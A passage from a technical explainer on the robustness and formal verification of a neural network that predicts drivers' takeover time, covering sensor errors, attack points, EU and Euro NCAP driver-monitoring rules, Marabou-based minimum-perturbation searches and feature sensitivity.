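The last step, scaling, divides each feature by its standard deviation. An error stays the same size relative to the feature's usual spread, but features that hardly varied in the training data become very sensitive to small errors. Throttle angle ranged only from 15 to 21 degrees. If its standard deviation were 1.5 degrees, a pedal sensor that read 1.5 degrees too high would shift the scaled input by 1 unit. Steering angle ranged from −180 to 114 degrees. If its standard deviation were 30 degrees, the same 1.5-degree error would shift the scaled input by 0.05 units.

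The heart features are an exception in DeepTake. Pakdamanian and colleagues scaled them so that the lowest value became 0 and the highest became 1. If RMSSD ranged from 25 to 43 milliseconds, the faulty reading of 55 would enter the network as 1.67, well above the training maximum of 1.

### Converting a perturbation to physical units

With standard scaling, a perturbation δ converts to physical units as follows:

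raw change = δ × standard deviation

If pupil diameter has a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres, as assumed earlier, a perturbation of 0.0265 scaled units would be about 0.013 millimetres. For steering, with a standard deviation of 30 degrees, it would be 0.8 degrees. For a heart feature scaled from 0 to 1, the perturbation is multiplied by the feature's range instead of its standard deviation. For RMSSD, that would be about half a millisecond.

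An eye tracker could easily be wrong by 0.013 millimetres, the size of the perturbation. A pupil's apparent width is its true width multiplied by the cosine of the viewing angle, so a 4-millimetre pupil appears 0.015 millimetres narrower from 5 degrees off-centre and 0.061 millimetres narrower from 10 degrees. Eye trackers can correct for the angle, but even a slightly imperfect correction could leave an error as large as the perturbation. DeepTake's published range includes zeros, and if those are real recordings, a 2-millimetre pupil recorded as 0 is an error about 150 times the size of the perturbation.

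Whether an error of this size reaches the model depends on how long it lasts. Suppose each pupil reading is typically off by 0.1 millimetres, independently of the others. Ten seconds of eye tracking give 600 readings, so the typical error in their average is 0.1/√600, or about 0.004 millimetres, which is less than a third of the perturbation. If the tracker instead reads 0.1 millimetres too high throughout, the average is off by the full 0.1 millimetres, or 0.2 scaled units. A sensor's error figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the error persists over the window.

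### Noise, drift, gaps and chosen changes

Errors in different features can also cancel or add up. In the earlier example, the classifier weights 25 features equally and the input is 0.04 scaled units from a straight boundary. If each feature has independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.008 units, most of the noise cancels, and the chance of crossing the boundary is about 1 in 3.5 million.

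If a single cause shifts all 25 features together, each by the same typical amount as before, and their effects add up, the chance of crossing rises to about 16%. Real drift falls between these two cases, because one cause usually affects only some features and their effects may partly cancel.

Light is a likely cause of drift. DeepTake records the diameter of each pupil separately, and both pupils shrink when the cabin gets brighter. Even if the tracker measures them perfectly, the network can make a wrong prediction if it has learned to associate small pupils with low mental workload. A longer window would not remove this error if the light stayed bright, and comparing the two eyes would not reveal it.

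When the software replaces a missing value with the mean, the input changes by the distance between the driver's true value and the mean. For a driver two standard deviations above average on a feature, that is two scaled units, while for an average driver it is close to zero. Tests that only vary each feature by a few hundredths of a unit therefore don't measure the effect of missing data.

### Where an attacker could act

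An attacker can interfere at several points between the driver and the model. Each requires a different kind of access and allows different changes.

| Point of attack | Access needed | What the attacker could change |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Influence over the driver's surroundings, such as the light, but no access to the electronics | Physically possible readings, usually several at once and with little precision |
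| Sensor | Physical access to the sensor, or control of its software or wireless connection | Readings from that sensor and the features based on them |
| Vehicle network | A connection to the car's internal network, or control of a component on it | Messages such as speed, steering angle and pedal position |
| Stored features | Control of software on the computer that runs the classifier | Any feature, including values that no sensor could produce |

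Small, carefully chosen changes are easiest to make to stored features, but an attacker with that much access could probably replace the prediction itself. Changing the features instead would mainly be useful if something else checked the prediction or if the attacker wanted to stay unnoticed. Altering the scene the sensors record requires the least access, but the change must still have an effect after smoothing and feature extraction, and its effect on the final feature values is hard to control.

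Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest that a smartwatch could supply the heart and skin signals. A watch belongs to the driver, connects wirelessly and may run other software, so the carmaker has little control over it. A false message on the vehicle network, by contrast, might also disturb other systems that use the same speed or steering data, which could expose the attack.

To find the most effective change, an attacker needs access to the data and either knowledge of the model or a way to observe how its predictions respond. DeepTake's code and implementation details are public, which would help an attacker target a system that copied the design. A manufacturer's model would normally be harder to inspect.

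### Inputs that cannot occur

One way to test a classifier is to let every feature vary within a small range around a recorded input. The range can include combinations of values that could never occur on a road. For example, if lane type is coded as 1 or 2, a value of 1.03 doesn't correspond to any lane type. The driver's side task in DeepTake is also a category, with no intermediate values between reading and using a phone.

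Small ranges also exclude the errors that occur in categorical features. Suppose a yes-or-no feature, coded 0 or 1, is evenly split in the data, so its standard deviation is 0.5. Recording the wrong answer changes it by two scaled units. A test that varies the feature by 0.0265 units produces only impossible values and misses the case where the car records the wrong answer.

A car's distances to the two edges of its lane depend on each other. In DeepTake's published ranges, the distance to the right edge runs from 0.73 to 2.4 metres and the distance to the left edge from 1.02 to 2.8 metres. The smallest right distance and the largest left distance add up to 3.53 metres, and the opposite pair adds up to 3.42. Both sums are close to the simulated lane's width of 3.5 metres, as expected if the software measured both distances from the middle of the car. A test that varies each distance independently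 over its range could combine 0.73 metres with 1.02, which would imply a lane 1.75 metres wide.

If a solver proves that the prediction stays the same throughout a range, the proof covers every realistic input in that range, even if the range also includes impossible ones. If the test finds an input that changes the prediction, the car may never encounter that input. The smallest change found may then be smaller than any realistic change with the same effect, in which case the test overstates the risk from ordinary errors.

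Discarding every inconsistent input would be a mistake, though. A real lane can't be 1.75 metres wide, but two faulty distance estimates can add up to that width, and an attacker who controls the stored features can enter any numbers. Checking that the two distances add up to the lane width would catch large inconsistencies, but not a change of 1 centimetre if the distance estimates normally vary by 5 centimetres.

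Simple rules like this work for a table of 25 features but not for camera images. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied networks that turn camera images into information for an automated car's control decisions. They found it difficult to specify the relevant images as mathematical constraints, so they trained a second model to recognise the relevant property of the input. The verification therefore depends partly on how well that model works.

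### What EU rules and Euro NCAP test

European rules cover systems that warn drowsy or distracted drivers, not takeover-time predictors, but the two often use the same signals. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2021) set out technical requirements and test procedures for drowsiness warnings and require the systems to minimise errors under real driving conditions. A system could meet this requirement for everyday performance and still be vulnerable to a rare or deliberate input.

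The requirement for distraction warnings applies from 7 July 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023). At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked down for 3.5 seconds, for example at a phone in their lap. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) allow another 1.5 seconds when the driver, the vehicle or the surroundings make detection harder, within limits the manufacturer declares.

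Under the annexes, a brief image-processing error or flick of the eyes must also not restart the count of how long the driver has looked down. Manufacturers choose how long an interruption the system tolerates, but it must be at least 50 milliseconds. Without this rule, one bad camera frame could delay the warning by several seconds.

Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but the organisation asks for a wider range of conditions. Manufacturers provide evidence that the system works across this range, and laboratories check a sample of their claims. The table compares the conditions for the EU's spot checks with the requirements in Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) and the laboratory conditions in its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026).

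| Variation | EU distraction spot check | Euro NCAP requirement | Euro NCAP spot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Minimal effect from sunlight, though the system must work day and night | From 1 to 100,000 lux | Even natural light, with no driving towards or away from direct sun |
| Eyewear | No glasses, unless the manufacturer allows them | Must work with clear lenses; may fail with very dark ones if the car tells the driver | Very dark sunglasses are one of four accessories |
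| Face and hair | No hat, mask or facial hair, unless the manufacturer allows them | Must work with masks and facial hair; may fail with hats or a fringe over the eyes if the car tells the driver | A cap, a brimless hat and a mask are the other accessories |
| Driver differences | At least one driver, with eyes near a reference point | Ages 16 to 80, both sexes, a wide range of heights, all skin tones and eye openings of 6 to 12 mm | A test driver within these ranges |

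The EU spot check therefore takes place under favourable conditions. It can confirm that the warning works, but provides little evidence of how well it works with glasses or glare. Euro NCAP's laboratories use a harder test, in which the driver wears one randomly chosen accessory each time. Combinations, such as a cap and a mask in poor light, remain untested. The eyewear requirements cover lenses that let through more than 70% or less than 15% of the light the camera uses, but nothing in between.

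If a listed obstruction stops the system from working, Euro NCAP gives the car up to ten seconds to inform the driver. A takeover model could use the same information to avoid treating a missing reading as an average one. For drowsiness, the laboratories rely mainly on the manufacturer's evidence, though they can investigate further.

The evidence may be weak. The dossier guidance suggests 43 test cases for each lighting level and each kind of eyewear or face covering. If a system passed all 43 and the cases were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7% at the 95% confidence level. The cases are probably not independent, because the guidance suggests only one to three people for most groups of age, skin tone and eye opening.

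Neither the EU spot-check conditions nor Euro NCAP's test procedure includes a search for the worst-case perturbation. Random selection makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare for particular tests, but it is unlikely to reveal a rare combination of small errors that changes a prediction. The EU annexes require either that the signal telling the driver the system has failed be protected against simple tampering, or that there be a second way to check that the system works. This protection does not cover the sensor data.

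The EU distraction warning may also be off when a takeover prediction would be most useful. Manufacturers are allowed to make it switch off automatically while an automated system does all the driving, if that system has its own suitable driver monitoring. In a car with automated lane keeping, the driver-availability checks in UN Regulation 157 then apply.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) lists a proposal for a UN regulation based on the EU distraction rules. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the proposal in March 2026.

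## The smallest change that alters the predicted category

Changing a few sensor readings and rerunning a classifier tests only those changes. An untried combination, perhaps a smaller one, might still alter the prediction. For the takeover-time network, Grese and colleagues instead used a solver, a program that can prove that no perturbation up to a certain size changes the predicted category. They measured this size for about 2,500 inputs.

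### Local and targeted robustness

Let x be the scaled features for one input and f(x) the category the network predicts. Each feature may move up or down by at most δ, independently of the others. With two features, the possible inputs fill a square around x with sides of length 2δ. With the takeover-time network's 25 features, they fill a 25-dimensional box:

B(x, δ) = all inputs x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every feature i

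The network has local robustness at x, for perturbations up to δ, if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B(x, δ)

Targeted robustness is a weaker property that rules out only one wrong category, t:

f(x′) ≠ t for every x′ in B(x, δ)

In *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu give the example of proving that small perturbations can't change a prediction from fast to slow. A change from slow to fast is more dangerous if the car uses the prediction to time its takeover request.

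The minimum perturbation is the smallest δ at which the property fails. In a five-category network, each input has four targeted minimums, one for each category the prediction could change to. The smallest of the four is the minimum for any change, so changing the prediction to a chosen category takes a perturbation at least that large.

This measure of change counts only the largest shift in any single feature. In the earlier two-feature classifier, the slow driver's straight-line distance to the decision boundary was 0.04 units, but shifting each feature by 0.04/1.4, or about 0.029 units, can reach it. With 25 features, the straight-line distance from the centre of the box to a corner is √25 × δ = 5δ, so a small δ can still allow a lot of movement in total.

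### Turning the network into constraints

The takeover-time network's hidden units, which output either a positive sum or zero, are called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A solver such as Marabou represents the network and the box as a set of constraints:

- Each feature lies between xᵢ − δ and xᵢ + δ.
- Each unit's sum equals its weights times the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant.
- For each ReLU, either the sum is at least zero and the output equals it, or the sum is at most zero and the output is zero.
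- Some other category scores at least as high as the original one.

If each ReLU is fixed as on or off, the remaining constraints for any one rival category are all linear, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve them quickly. But the takeover-time network has 50 hidden units, which allow 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, combinations of on and off. Solvers avoid checking most of them because, in a small box, many units' sums can't change sign. Those units have only one possible state, so the solver splits the problem into cases only for the others.

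Marabou combines linear programming with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which searches through logical alternatives while checking the arithmetic of each. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), the tool began as a new implementation of an earlier procedure, Reluplex, with its own linear-programming engine.

If the solver finishes, it returns SAT or UNSAT. SAT, short for satisfiable, means that some input in the box meets all the constraints, and the solver returns that input as a counterexample. Since the constraints describe a failure, UNSAT means that no input in the box causes that failure, so the whole box is a verified region. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

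A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but an UNSAT answer is harder to check and covers only the inputs that the constraints describe. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used Marabou on a network that parks a simulated car. All six of their queries about dangerous actions returned UNSAT for sensor readings recorded in three situations with a risk of collision. When they added random noise to the laser-scanner readings, one of those queries returned SAT in 11% of cases. They leave ranges of inputs to future work, so the original proofs seem to apply only to the individual recorded inputs, not to ranges around them.

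### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take an invented network with two features, g for how long the driver looked away and v for the car's speed, both in scaled units. It has two ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, g + v − 1)

h₂ = max(0, v − g + 0.5)

The slow category's score minus the fast category's is

D = h₁ − 2h₂

The network predicts "slow" if D is above zero and "fast" otherwise. For a driver with g = 1 and v = 0.4, h₁ is 0.4. The sum inside h₂ is −0.1, so h₂ is 0. D is therefore 0.4, and the network predicts "slow".

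If h₂ stayed off, D would equal g + v − 1. The quickest way to lower it would be to reduce both features, and the prediction would change at δ = 0.2. But h₂ can turn on. When g falls and v rises by the same amount, h₁ stays the same while the sum inside h₂ grows. With both units on,

D = (g + v − 1) − 2(v − g + 0.5) = 3g − v − 2

At the corner of the box where g = 1 − δ and v = 0.4 + δ, this is 0.6 − 4δ, which reaches zero at δ = 0.15. The only other way to change the prediction is to turn h₁ off, which takes a perturbation of at least 0.2. The minimum perturbation is therefore 0.15, a quarter less than the 0.2 calculated from the units that were on at the start. If one scaled unit were 2 seconds of looking away and 5 miles per hour, as assumed earlier, this perturbation would change the readings by 0.3 seconds and 0.75 miles per hour.

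Suppose a solver tests the box with δ = 0.125. It can first calculate the range of each unit separately. In this box, h₁ is at least 0.15 and h₂ is at most 0.15, so D is at least 0.15 − 2 × 0.15 = −0.15. This bound doesn't rule out a negative D. It is too pessimistic because h₁ is lowest when the speed is low and h₂ is highest when the speed is high, and the speed can't be both at once.

The solver then splits the problem. With h₂ off, D is at least 0.15, and with h₂ on, it is at least 0.1. Both are positive, so the answer is UNSAT. For boxes with δ below 0.1, the separate ranges would have been enough without a split. Larger boxes take longer to verify partly because more units can change state inside them.

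### Finding the minimum by binary search

Each query tests one value of δ. A larger box contains every smaller box around the same input, so any counterexample in a smaller box is also in the larger one. As δ grows, the answer therefore changes from UNSAT to SAT only once. Binary search finds the switch by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the range that must contain it. The table shows the first six queries for the hand-worked network, starting from a range of 0 to 1.

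| δ tested | Lowest D in the box | Answer | Minimum perturbation lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.4 | SAT | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.4 | SAT | 0 and 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.1 | UNSAT | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | −0.15 | SAT | 0.125 and 0.1875 |
| 0.15625 | −0.025 | SAT | 0.125 and 0.15625 |
| 0.140625 | 0.0375 | UNSAT | 0.140625 and 0.15625 |

Each query halves the remaining range, so narrowing it from 1 to less than 0.00001 takes 17 queries however complex the network is, though each query may be slow. The search ends with a size that the solver has proved safe and a slightly larger one for which it has found a counterexample. If a query times out, the gap between the two sizes may stay wide.

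### What the 2021 experiment found

Grese and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the takeover-time network's prediction to any other category. For 500 "slow" inputs, they also searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction to "fast".

| Change tested | Inputs | Mean minimum perturbation | Smallest | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To any other category | about 2,500 | 0.0265 | 0.00011 | 4.9 minutes |
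| From slow to fast | 500 | 0.0739 | 0.0013 | 10.7 minutes |

For a change to any other category, the largest minimum perturbation was 0.658 scaled units, about 6,000 times the smallest. The spread is so wide that the mean, 0.0265, is a poor guide to any one driver. But no minimum perturbation can be negative, so the mean would be higher if more than 26.5% of them were 0.1 or above. Therefore, for at least 73% of the inputs, some combination of shifts smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation changes the prediction.

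For slow inputs, the smallest change that altered the predicted category averaged roughly 0.026, about the same as for other inputs. The smallest change that altered the prediction to fast averaged about 2.8 times as much. This is encouraging, but some increase was inevitable, because the smallest change to one particular category can't be lower than the smallest change to any category for the same input. The two means also come from different samples, so some of the difference could be due to which inputs the researchers tested.

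A higher mean doesn't give every driver more protection either. Suppose the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted category is 0.01 for one driver's input and 0.04 for another's, and the smallest that changes it to fast is 0.01 for the first and 0.13 for the second. The means are 0.025 for any change and 0.07 for a change to fast, again a ratio of 2.8, but the first driver has no extra protection.

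The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction from slow to fast, 0.0013, is more worrying than the smallest that changes the prediction at all, even though it is about 12 times as large. Some drivers' true takeover times lie close to the limit between two neighbouring categories, and even a good classifier has to switch near them. No takeover time is close to both slow and fast, so when a tiny perturbation moves the prediction from one to the other, the cause is more likely to be the shape of the network's decision boundary than a borderline driver. Testing more inputs might lower either minimum but could not raise it.

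A search for one target category can also miss other harmful changes. In the worked example of a late handover, a driver who needed 6.5 seconds was late if the network predicted either of the two fastest categories. The controller's designer would need to run a targeted search for each category and use the smaller of the two changes found.

The search is too slow to run while driving, because an answer that arrives five minutes after the sensor readings is too late for that handover. The 2,500 searches would take about eight and a half days if run one after another. The slow-to-fast searches took longer on average, probably because they had to test larger boxes, where more ReLUs can change state.

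### Why the minimum is not a failure rate

The solver searches for the worst combination of shifts across all 25 features. Ordinary noise rarely produces that combination because independent errors mostly cancel. In the earlier example with 25 equally weighted features and a straight boundary, noise with a standard deviation three times the minimum perturbation would change the predicted category only about 5% of the time. If only one feature affected the prediction, the same noise would change the category about 37% of the time.

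Failure rates can therefore differ greatly for the same minimum perturbation, depending on how many features contribute and whether their errors occur together. In the hand-worked network, which has only two features, a box with δ = 0.16 is just above the minimum size, and counterexamples fill a small triangle in one corner. A randomly chosen point in the box has about a 1 in 400 chance of landing in that triangle.

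The minimum is more useful as a guarantee that the prediction will stay the same if every feature's error is below it, whether the errors come from random noise, drift or an attacker. For an input with the mean minimum of 0.0265, the error in pupil diameter would have to stay below the 0.013 millimetres calculated earlier, and the other 24 features would have to meet similar limits.

### A stable prediction can still be wrong

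A local robustness check compares the network's predictions with each other, not with the driver's actual takeover time. A network that always predicted "fast" would be perfectly robust but wrong about every slow driver. The takeover-time network's reported accuracy is 86%, and some of the roughly 14% of test inputs it misclassifies may be inside large verified regions, where it is proven to keep giving the same wrong prediction.

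A perturbation that corrects a wrong prediction still counts as a failure of robustness. If the driver actually looks away for longer, a prediction that stays the same may become wrong.

Image-classifier researchers combine accuracy and stability in one measure, certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier (a solver or similar program) proves the prediction stable. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report figures for two networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Each colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. The standard network was 83.5% accurate, with a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A wider version was more accurate (85.4%) but had a lower certified accuracy (60.3%).

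However, the wider network may be at least as stable as the standard one. The verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of test images for the wider network and 6.6% for the standard one, and certified accuracy counts those images as failures. If all of them were stable, the wider network would score higher.

### What current verifiers can handle

The annual competition is a good measure of how much verifiers have improved since 2021. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed in 2025, on 16 main and nine additional sets of test problems. The 2026 results cover 24 main and six additional sets and 13 tools, which did not include Marabou. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems (94%) by finding either a proof or a valid counterexample for each.

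The leading tools use graphics processors to calculate bounds for many parts of a network at once. These bounds are much tighter than separate ranges for each unit. As in the hand-worked example, the tools split the problem only when the bounds are too loose. The table lists the best result for several kinds of network.

| Task | Input values that can vary | Adjustable numbers in the network | Solved by the best tool |
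|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 30 | 4,000 | 100% |
| Advising aircraft to avoid collisions | 5 | 13,000 | 100% |
| Recognising objects as the camera moves | 5,376 | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 99% |
| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 80% |
| Sorting larger photographs into 200 classes | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 89% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,000 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 80% |
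| Classifying full-size photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 100% |

The sentence classifiers are the closest match to the takeover-time network, which has 25 inputs and roughly 1,200 parameters. Their single hidden layer has 128 ReLUs, more than twice as many as the whole takeover-time network. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems with a limit of 20 seconds per problem. On the aircraft networks, which have 300 hidden units in six layers, α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds per query. The tools of 2026 could probably repeat the 2021 experiment in seconds per query, although a full search would still take several queries for each input.

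The percentages for image networks depend heavily on the problems chosen by the people who proposed each set. The α,β-CROWN team, itself a competitor, proposed the two sets of photographs with 100 and 200 classes. It left out images that a basic method could verify, so the results understate how many ordinary images the tools could handle. The full-size photographs made up only 18 problems, with perturbations ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. The perfect score shows that a verifier can handle a network with 138 million adjustable numbers in some cases, but not that it can prove the network stable against large changes.

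No tool proved any traffic-sign prediction stable. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems, and the other nine remained unsolved. The most accurate of the three networks recognised 96% of German test signs, so high accuracy was again little evidence of stability. However, the test used only three images per network and allowed changes of up to 15 steps in each colour value.

Verifiers can also make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 results from the tool NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. On a set of small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the next best tool solved 123. The set's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose faulty verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere, so its perfect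 score needs independent confirmation.

A counterexample very close to the decision boundary may change the prediction on one computer but not on another, because the two round calculations differently. A binary search for the minimum perturbation ends with a counterexample close to the boundary, so it is prone to this problem. For 2026, the organisers fixed the software used to check counterexamples and required the altered input to lie exactly within the permitted range. The safest check is to run the counterexample on the software and hardware that the car will use.

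### Could they verify a camera-based driver model?

In 2020, Cheng and colleagues called it extremely challenging to verify networks that work from camera images, partly because these networks can have millions of units. The 2026 results show that size is now less of an obstacle. A cabin-camera image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, the same number as the full-size photographs in the competition, so a current verifier might well be able to prove that faint changes to the pixels of one such image can't alter a driver monitor's prediction.

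Real changes in a car, such as sunglasses or low sun, can alter thousands of pixels by far more than 2 steps out of 255. The competition's camera-movement problems are closer to real conditions, but their examples allow a shift of only 0.01 millimetres or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Vibration alone could easily shift a camera in a moving car by more than that. A box large enough to include such changes would also include vast numbers of images that no camera could record, and some of those images would probably change the prediction.

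One alternative is to put a second network in front of the classifier to generate realistic images from a few settings, so that the verifier varies the settings instead of the pixels. In a competition problem proposed by Marabou's developers, the generator slants images of handwritten digits, and six tools solved all 72 cases. A driver-monitor version might vary the light or the angle of the head. Its proofs would cover only images the generator can produce, and a poor generator could leave out the kind of glare that causes problems on the road.

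Video makes the problem even larger. Ten seconds at 30 frames a second would give 300 images with about 45 million values, nearly 40 times as many as the largest input in the 2026 competition. That input came from a set of six problems that the tools solved by finding counterexamples, not by proving stability. None of the problems described for the competition involves a driver monitor.

For now, verifying a takeover model in two parts is more practical. A camera network first measures features such as gaze direction and pupil size, and a small network uses these to predict the takeover category. Verifiers can analyze the small network exactly. Engineers would have to measure the camera network's errors separately, under glare and when drivers wear sunglasses, and compare them with the small network's minimum perturbations.

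## Which inputs change the prediction most easily

Grese and colleagues changed all 25 features at once to measure how close an input is to a decision boundary. They also varied one feature at a time to find which ones affect the prediction most. The takeover-time network was most sensitive to the manual steering-wheel signal and least sensitive to the horizontal position of the driver's fixations.

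### One feature at a time

Single-feature sensitivity is how small a change to one feature, with the others fixed, alters the predicted category. The prediction is stable for feature i, up to a change of δ, if

f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ and every other feature keeps its value

The feature's minimum perturbation is the smallest δ at which this fails, and a smaller minimum means a more sensitive feature. The solver and the binary search work as before, except that only one of the 25 features can vary.

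An asymmetric test gives decreases and increases their own limits:

xᵢ − δneg ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + δpos

The ordinary minimum is the smaller of the two. In the network solved by hand earlier, the driver with g = 1 (looking away) and v = 0.4 (speed) gets these results:

| Change | Smallest size that turns "slow" into "fast" |
|---|---|
| Less looking away | 0.2 |
| More looking away | no size does |
| Lower speed | 0.4 |
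| Higher speed | 0.6 |
| Both features together | 0.15 |

Either lowering or raising the speed can change this prediction. A lower speed reduces the activation of the unit that counts towards "slow", and a higher speed activates the unit that counts against it.

Grese and Pasareanu suggest that asymmetric tests can identify biases in a network. This takes some judgement, because many asymmetries are sensible. A driver who has looked away less should be more likely to get a "fast" prediction, so the first two rows of the table don't suggest a bias. An asymmetry points to a bias only if the direction of the change is unrelated to how quickly people actually take over.

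### Why single-feature tests miss joint effects

Changing only one feature is a special case of allowing all of them to change. So for the same input, the smallest change that alters the prediction is never smaller when only one feature can change than when all of them can.

The earlier linear classifier, s = 0.8g + 0.6v − 1, gives one driver a score of 0.04. To change this driver's prediction, looking away alone must fall by 0.04/0.8 = 0.05 units, or speed alone by 0.04/0.6, about 0.067. If both fall, 0.029 units each is enough, as calculated earlier. An engineer who tested errors of 0.04 on each feature separately would find no change in the prediction, although lowering both by 0.04 at once would reverse it.

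For a straight boundary, the single-feature minimums determine the joint one:

1/δ(all) = 1/δ₁ + 1/δ₂ + … + 1/δₙ

For a linear classifier, the smallest equal change to all features that reaches the decision boundary is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. With a score of 1 and weights of 20 and 15, that is 1/35, or about 0.029 units. With 25 equally weighted features and the same score, changing one feature alone would take 0.2 units, but changing all of them together would take only 0.008 units each. Testing each feature separately at 0.1 units would therefore miss how easily the prediction can change. The formula doesn't work for networks with nonlinear decision boundaries, so finding their smallest joint change requires a separate search.

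Sometimes no single feature can change the prediction. Suppose a classifier predicts "fast" if the driver has either their eyes on the road or a hand on the wheel. For a driver with both, the prediction changes only if both readings are wrong. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls a set of features a contrastive explanation if changing them together can change the prediction but changing only some of them cannot. Testing one feature at a time finds only the sets that contain a single feature.

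*Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) ranks features using sets of features that can change the prediction when altered together, so features that matter only in combination also get credit. The basic definition allows the features in a set to take any value, so it identifies which readings would have to be wrong to change the prediction, but not how large the errors would have to be.

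### The 2021 ranking

Grese and colleagues ran their sensitivity tests on about 2,500 inputs. The joint searches, which changed features together, used a set of about the same size. In those searches, the smallest change that altered the prediction averaged 0.0265 scaled units. If both used the same inputs, the average for changing the steering signal alone can't be lower than that, even though steering was the most sensitive feature.

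The ranking can depend on how the search handles large changes. Some features may never alter the prediction, however far they move, so the search needs an upper limit. If the average change needed to alter the prediction counts inputs that reach this limit at the limit's value, or leaves them out, an insensitive feature will look more sensitive than it is. It would be useful to report the share of inputs for which a feature can alter the prediction at all, alongside the average.

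A ranking in scaled units also doesn't account for how accurate each sensor is. Suppose the smallest change that alters the prediction were 0.3 units for steering and 0.6 units for pupil diameter. The 1.5-degree steering error from earlier was 0.05 units, a sixth of the steering minimum, while the 0.1-millimetre pupil error was 0.2 units, a third of the pupil minimum. The pupil measurement would then deserve attention first, although the network is less sensitive to it.

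Eye tracking can still matter even though horizontal fixation position ranks low. In a separate statistical model, Pakdamanian and colleagues found that the sequence of fixations significantly affected takeover time and quality, as did speed. That model measured how takeovers varied with each feature across the experiment, whereas a sensitivity test measures how a trained network's prediction changes when a reading is altered. The two results can differ and both be correct, and here they also concern different eye features.

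### Steering to the left

In the asymmetric tests, the network reacted more to negative than to positive changes in the current steering-wheel signal. Grese and colleagues attribute this to the simulator scenario, in which the obstacle was always on the right, so the cars always moved left during the takeover. If they are right, the network learned a pattern specific to the experiment rather than one that applies to drivers in general.

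This explanation is hard to reconcile with their statement that they used only data from before the takeover request. Drivers swerve after the request, so the network's data should not have included the swerve.

A movement that every driver makes can't distinguish fast drivers from slow ones, but its timing could. If the recordings ran slightly past the request, the drivers already steering left would be those who had taken over quickly, and the network could learn to associate leftward steering with fast takeovers. Alternatively, the training data may have included so few right turns that the network's response to positive changes is mostly arbitrary.

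The DeepTake study, which very probably used the same recordings, offers several ways for a swerve to get into the data without a mistake in the timing:

- Participants could leave their side task and resume control whenever they liked, so some may have spotted the obstacle and steered before the alarm.
- When a hazard came without an alarm, the researchers had to choose some other moment at which to end the ten-second window. If they chose the takeover itself, the window could include the start of the swerve.
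- The whole session took about an hour, including training and breaks, so the situations came roughly a minute apart. Some windows may contain the end of the previous manual drive.

DeepTake's published feature ranges also give some reason to suspect that its inputs were recorded after the alarm. The alarm sounded about 140 metres before the hazard, so any distance recorded earlier should be above 140 metres, but the published range is 98 to 131 metres. The steering angles run from −180 to 114 degrees, far more than a car needs to stay in its lane on a highway. Neither range is proof, because the alarm distance was approximate and varied with speed, and the ranges may cover more of the drive than the model used.

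The claim about the obstacle also needs qualification. Pakdamanian and colleagues describe an obstacle in the car's own lane. That fits an obstacle "on the right" if the car was in the right-hand lane, with free space only to its left. But 18 of each participant's 45 situations were false alarms with no hazard to avoid, so a forced move to the left can explain at most the other 27.

Someone with the original recordings could resolve most of this by using the timestamps to check whether any window extends past its request, and whether the driver or the automation was steering at the time. They would also need to confirm that negative values mean left. Retraining the network on windows that end a second before the request would show how much of the asymmetry, and of the 86% accuracy, depends on the last moments. Testing the scenario explanation would require new drives with the obstacle on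 the left in half of them. The asymmetry should largely disappear if it came from the scenario.

If readings from after the takeover request got into the data, the network relied on information that a car wouldn't have when deciding whether to send a request, and its reported accuracy is too high. If the drivers did steer left before the request, the network may misjudge people wherever the free lane is on the right, as it usually is in countries that drive on the left.

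### How much a feature contributes

In 2022, researchers in the Safe-SCAD project instead used feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the features according to how much each contributed. They applied three attribution methods to 3,000 samples.

SHAP borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when those features have this driver's values and the rest vary. The score of feature i is a weighted average, over all sets S of the other features, of how much v changes when i joins the set:

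SHAPᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

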